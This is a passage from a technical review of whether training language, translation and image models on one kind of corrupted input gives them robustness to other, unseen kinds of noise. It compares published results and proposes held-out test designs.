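Training on one kind of noise helped with another mainly when the first included the second as a special case. A full scramble can produce any order of letters, including a single swap, and transfer from full scrambles to swaps was 90%, compared with 3% from swaps to full scrambles. Training on wrong keys did not help with scrambles, and training on any of the three kinds of reordering lowered the score on wrong keys in all three languages.

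The filters may explain this. After training on full scrambles, each filter gave its six letters nearly equal weights, so it added the letters up and ignored their order. This works for any reordering, but a network that recognises a word by its set of letters has less information to use when one of them is wrong. Belinkov and Bisk also built a network that averages a word's letters, and it had the same weakness. After training on clean French text, it scored 4.3 on wrong keys, about half the score of the network with filters.

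No type of artificial noise helped much with human errors. Training on both scrambled letters and wrong keys raised the score on human errors from 17.4 to 18.7 in French and from 14.0 to 15.6 in German, but lowered it from 10.2 to 8.7 in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk inspected about 40 German errors. A third were spelled as pronounced, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out letters, which their artificial noise never did.

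Training on human errors did work, partly because the misspellings in the training and test text came from the same list. The network could therefore memorize many of them. But Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, so the network never saw those words spelled correctly in training. This probably explains the loss of almost 14 points on clean text.

Training on a mixture of noises protected the network against every noise in the mixture, but against little else. The mixture of three lowered the network's score on clean French text by 5.6 points. On human errors, the network scored 3 to 4 points lower, depending on the language, than when it was trained on those errors alone. The model must also be flexible enough to learn everything in the mixture. The network that averages letters failed when trained on it, scoring 3.1 in French even on clean text.

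These were small networks trained from scratch on one task. A current language model's pretraining text already contains many typos, so the model starts with some of the tolerance that these networks had to learn from the noise.

### Artificial edits and human variation

In *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) tested M2M-100, a pretrained model that translates between 100 languages, on different phrasings of a sentence that should all lead to the same English translation. The phrasings are correct language, so they are a milder test than misspellings, but the model often failed on them. It correctly translated a Portuguese sentence with the common word for "please", but translated a rarer expression for "please" as "For obsession".

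The data came from the language-learning company Duolingo, whose users had supplied hundreds of accepted translations for each English sentence. Bremerman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten random human variants of each sentence. For comparison, they used only the most common variant and nine artificially altered copies of it. In Hungarian and Portuguese, they made the copies by changing capitalization and inserting, deleting or replacing letters. In Japanese, they used rules that imitate real variation, such as changing or dropping a pronoun. The table gives BLEU scores on the full range of human variants.

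| Fine-tuning | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Most common variant only | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Most common variant + nine artificial copies | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Ten human variants | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Bremerman and colleagues conclude that artificial edits bring some of the benefit of human variants, but this holds only in comparison with the untuned model. The second row is the fairer baseline because it uses the same sentences without the edits. Compared with that baseline, the artificial copies changed scores by between −1.4 and 1.6 points, so nearly all their apparent benefit came from practice with this kind of sentence. Even the Japanese rules, which came closest to real variation, added nothing.

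Tolerance learned from human variants did carry over to other languages. After tuning on Hungarian, Japanese and Portuguese together, the score rose from 45.5 to 68.5 for Korean and from 56.6 to 69.1 for Vietnamese, neither of which was in the tuning data. But the tuned models lost some accuracy on text from other sources and on other kinds of noise.

Bremerman and colleagues cite a more favorable finding on artificial noise, a 2019 paper by Karpukhin and others titled *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how well the artificial edits cover the natural ones. For example, letter edits can imitate misspellings but not the replacement of one polite phrase with another.

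### From damaged photographs to new ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared artificial and natural changes on a larger scale in image recognition. They tested 204 classifiers of everyday photographs, including 86 designed or trained to resist some kind of change. They used 38 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, and new photographs that other researchers had collected separately.

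A more accurate classifier usually does better on new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the ordinary test. They define

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on the ordinary test).

Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the usual test score 70% on the new photographs, and those that score 85% on the usual test score 76% on the photographs. If a training method raises a model's score from 80% to 85% on the usual test and from 70% to 76% on the photographs, the model's effective robustness is still zero. Any other way of raising its score on the usual test to 85% would have produced the same six-point gain on the photographs.

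After this adjustment for accuracy, tolerance of artificial corruption was a poor guide to robustness on new photographs. Its correlation with effective robustness on one set of them was only 0.24. Models trained on blurred images or images with altered brightness did little better on new photographs than expected from their ordinary accuracy.

There were exceptions. Training with a combination of two methods that distort images in varied ways gave accuracy 11.2 points above the prediction on paintings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects. Models trained on images with the most damaging small change to each pixel scored 6.7 points above the prediction on difficult video frames. But this training lowered their accuracy so much that they still averaged 8.5 points lower on those frames than comparable models without it.

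The study compares existing models and does not test every pairing of training and test corruption. Its new photographs differ from the old ones in scenes and objects, but have no added damage. A photograph from a shaky camera is much closer to simulated blur than these new photographs are, so tolerance could well transfer better to real camera faults than these results suggest.

### Two noises, two tests

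Tao and colleagues tested a few combinations of training and test corruption on newer models. Training on misspelt copies made their sentence-embedding model somewhat more tolerant of misspellings. On the fitted curve, its score halved when about 11% of characters were wrong, instead of 8%. The training did not help with missing words. Another version, trained on a mixture of wrong characters, missing words and keyboard typos, did at least as well against wrong characters, with its score halving at 12%, and kept its tolerance of missing words.

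Language models behaved differently in a study by Tao and colleagues. They trained the upper layers of several models on text with either wrong characters or missing words, then measured how far 10% damage shifted the next-token predictions. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better.

| Training noise | 10% of characters wrong | 10% of words missing |
|---|---|---|
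| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Wrong characters | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Missing words | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Taken at face value, the result is 100% transfer between characters and words in both directions. No other result here comes close, and there are several reasons to doubt this one.

The average for training on characters covers nine models, and the average for training on words covers six. In other fine-tuning runs by Tao and colleagues, the gain depended heavily on how well a model tolerated noise beforehand. Models whose top prediction already stayed the same under 10% noise more than 60% of the time did not improve, while those below 50% gained 7 to 16 points. Averages over different groups of models may therefore not be comparable.

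The comparison also lacks a model trained for equally long on clean text, the kind of baseline that changed the interpretation of the translation results. It measures only the shift in predictions. Tao and colleagues did measure the accuracy of noise-tuned models, but only on character noise, so their data don't show whether training on text with missing words helps a language model answer misspelt questions.

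### Tests that stop short of unseen noise

Garg and Beck's experiment could have been a good test of whether tolerance of erasures carries over to substitutions. They trained only on zeros and tested on zeros, wrong numbers within the sequence's normal range and wrong numbers outside it. In the original model, a probe on the first layer detected sequences containing zeros almost perfectly (AUC 0.98) but had trouble with both kinds of wrong number. A model could therefore learn to skip zeros without learning to detect a plausible wrong number. Separate tolerance figures for each kind of corruption would show whether this happened.

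Garg and Beck drew a single replacement value for each sequence and put it in every damaged position, which also made the wrong numbers easier to spot than if each had been drawn separately. In one example, 10476 appears four times among 40 numbers.

Garg and Beck's fine-tuned Llama-3-8B improved on several of the four kinds of damage in its test. But they do not state which of the four its training examples contained, so these gains may come from training on the same noise.

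Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned four models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions. They damaged none, some or all of the instructions by removing function words, by deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words, or by adding misspellings. Training and testing both used these six kinds of damage in equal shares, so the test included no new kinds.

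Even when the training and test noise matched, the gains were small. With every test instruction damaged, Llama-3.1-70B scored 72.8% on MMLU after training on damaged instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. On clean test instructions, it scored 78.6% and 78.1%, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved more on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. With all test instructions damaged, it scored 50.6% after clean training and 54.8% after training with half of the instructions damaged. It had scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning. The noisy training therefore avoided a loss that clean training had caused, but did not make the model more tolerant than it was before tuning.

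Their results on GSM8K are hard to use. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, tuned on clean instructions, scored 90.0% when no test instructions were damaged, 15.3% when a quarter were and 55.0% when all were. Accuracy is unlikely to rise as more instructions are damaged. The numbers would make sense if the score was the number of correct answers to damaged questions divided by the total number of questions.

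Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on single kinds of noise, once with function words removed and once with words shuffled. They tested these versions only on clean benchmarks, where the MMLU score changed by less than half a point. Testing each version on the other five kinds of noise would have shown whether tolerance for the kind it was trained on carries over to them.

Another kind of transfer is to a new subject. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) tuned a model to summarise news, then tested it with damaged prompts on biomedical articles. Its method did better than the alternatives it tried. This is encouraging for anyone with training data in only one field, but it does not establish transfer to another kind of noise.

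### The results side by side

The table lists the clearest comparisons between different training and test conditions. A dash means the comparison includes no figure for clean inputs. The baseline for the Hungarian model was trained on the same sentences without edits.

| Source and model | Trained on | Tested on | Without and with the training | Change on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Beck, number sequences | Zeros, 50% | Higher rates, probably of zeros | Accuracy reaches one half at 40% damage, then at 90% | −0.2 points |
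| Belinkov and Bisk, French | All letters scrambled | Swapped letters | BLEU 10.5, then 39.5 | −3.0 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | All letters scrambled | Wrong keys | BLEU 8.3, then 3.1 | −3.0 |
| Belinkov and Bisk, French | Scrambled letters and wrong keys | Human errors | BLEU 17.4, then 18.7 | −3.3 |
| Bremerman and colleagues, Hungarian | Letter edits | Human variants | BLEU 52.7, then 51.3 | – |
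| Tao and colleagues, sentence embeddings | Wrong characters | Missing words | No gain | Small loss |
| Tao and colleagues, language models | Missing words | Wrong characters | Divergence 0.30, then 0.17 | – |
| Tao and colleagues, language models | Wrong characters | Missing words | Divergence 0.17, then 0.15 | – |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, computer code | Masked tokens | Wrong tokens | Errors located 17.3%, then 39.3% | – |
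| Panebianco and colleagues, corrector | Ordinary misspellings | Flipped bits | Wrong words 38.6%, then 26.4% | – |

Only the last row involves flipped bits, and it describes a separate spelling corrector. The corrector removed about a third of the wrong words without any training on bit errors. It would presumably do much worse on flipped bits in token numbers, because those errors leave no misspelt word to correct.

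The code models are an intermediate case. Training with masks alone helped them, but much less than training that included wrong tokens, as the theory of erasures would suggest. For vision-language models, tolerance carried over in at least one held-out test, where models that Parikh and colleagues had trained on noisy visual tokens gained two to three points on images with damaged pixels.

### Why one noise might help with another

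Tolerance may carry over because different kinds of corruption look similar once the text is split into tokens. A wrong letter breaks a familiar token into fragments, and a missing word removes the token altogether. Either way, the model has to rely more on the surrounding words, so training on one kind could help with the other. The early translation networks took letters as input, so for them a scrambled word and a mistyped one had less in common.

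This account does not fit all of Tao and colleagues' results. Their embedding models also read tokens, yet training on wrong characters did not help them with missing words. And if training on missing words had taught language models to work around them, the largest gain should have been on missing words. Instead, it lowered the divergence for missing words by only 0.02 and the divergence for wrong characters by 0.13. The difference may partly reflect a limit on what training can achieve. Dropping a word removes information, so even an ideal model should change some of its predictions, while a misspelt word often still contains enough to recover the original.

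The two training noises gave the same averages to two decimal places, which could also mean that further training simply made the models less confident. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 0.9 after clean text and 0.3 after damaged text. The divergence is 0.21. If training moves every prediction halfway towards 0.5, the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.4, and the divergence falls to 0.05. The model still favours the wrong token after damaged text. Establishing tolerance therefore requires checking accuracy as well as divergence.

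Some training produces general tolerance even without noise. Tao and colleagues trained eight pretrained text encoders on pairs of intact sentences in which one implies the other. Before this training, the encoders' fitted scores fell halfway to the floor when 7 to 33% of words were missing, depending on the encoder. Afterwards, it took 44 to 49%. The encoders had learned to give similar vectors to sentences with related meanings, and a sentence that loses a few words usually keeps most of its meaning. Part of the improvement may come from the poor starting point, because these encoders were not originally trained to compare sentences.

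Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, aim for general tolerance directly. Their method, JACHESS, penalises a model whose internal vectors change quickly when its input embeddings change. The speed of change is in the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Computing all of J would take too long, so they use the fact that, for a suitable random vector v,

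average of ‖vᵀJ‖² = sum of the squares of all entries of J.

Suppose J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), so the squares of its entries add up to 14. The product vᵀJ is (1, 5) when v = (1, 1) and (1, −1) when v = (1, −1). The squared lengths of these products are 26 and 2, which average to 14. Averaging over a few random vectors therefore estimates the sum of squares without computing the full matrix. JACHESS also uses second derivatives to penalise curvature.

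The method uses no corrupted examples, so every kind of noise in a test is unseen. Jukić and Šnajder report better accuracy and better-calibrated probabilities on ordinary language tasks. Cohen and colleagues found that adversarial training on embeddings did not help with deleted letters. This method may have the same weakness on damaged text, because the embedding of a wrong token can be far from the clean one, where the penalty never applied.

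Training first on artificial data can also help a model learn despite several kinds of noise in its training text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tests models that learn from artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. One kind of sequence lowered the final loss under all three types of damage to the pretraining data, and on naturally noisy web text. This is only indirect evidence that tolerance carries over to unseen corruption, because learning well from noisy text is a different skill from answering a damaged prompt.

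A more ordinary explanation is that tuned models get better at the task. A model that follows instructions more reliably will score higher on any test, clean or corrupted, even if it is no more tolerant of corruption. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher overall, but in many cases typos lowered their scores by at least as many points. On school maths problems in several languages, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. Better instruction following therefore cannot explain a smaller drop, though it can easily explain a higher score on noisy text.

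### What a convincing test would need

A test of whether tolerance carries over to unseen corruption should hold out noise that affects the input differently from the noise used in training. Swapped letters would be a weak test for a model trained on inserted, deleted and replaced letters, because all four break words into unfamiliar tokens. Reasonable groups would be letter errors, missing tokens with a marker, missing tokens without one, and wrong tokens that are valid words. Holding out each group in turn and training on the other three takes four runs per model.

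Each run also needs two comparison models. One is trained on the same examples without noise, and comparing against it removes the benefit of practice with the task from the measured gain. The other is trained on the held-out noise and gives the denominator of T. Without this second model, we can't tell whether a gain of three points is most of what training can achieve or only a small part.

The training mixture for a radio link should contain every kind of damage the designer expects, because mixtures have protected models much more reliably against the kinds of damage they include than against other kinds. The best held-out set would be inputs recorded from the link, with their real bursts and leftover errors. The trainer can compare accuracy on these recordings with accuracy on simulated errors at the same token error rate. If accuracy is clearly lower on the recordings, the mixture is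 probably missing a kind of error that the link produces.
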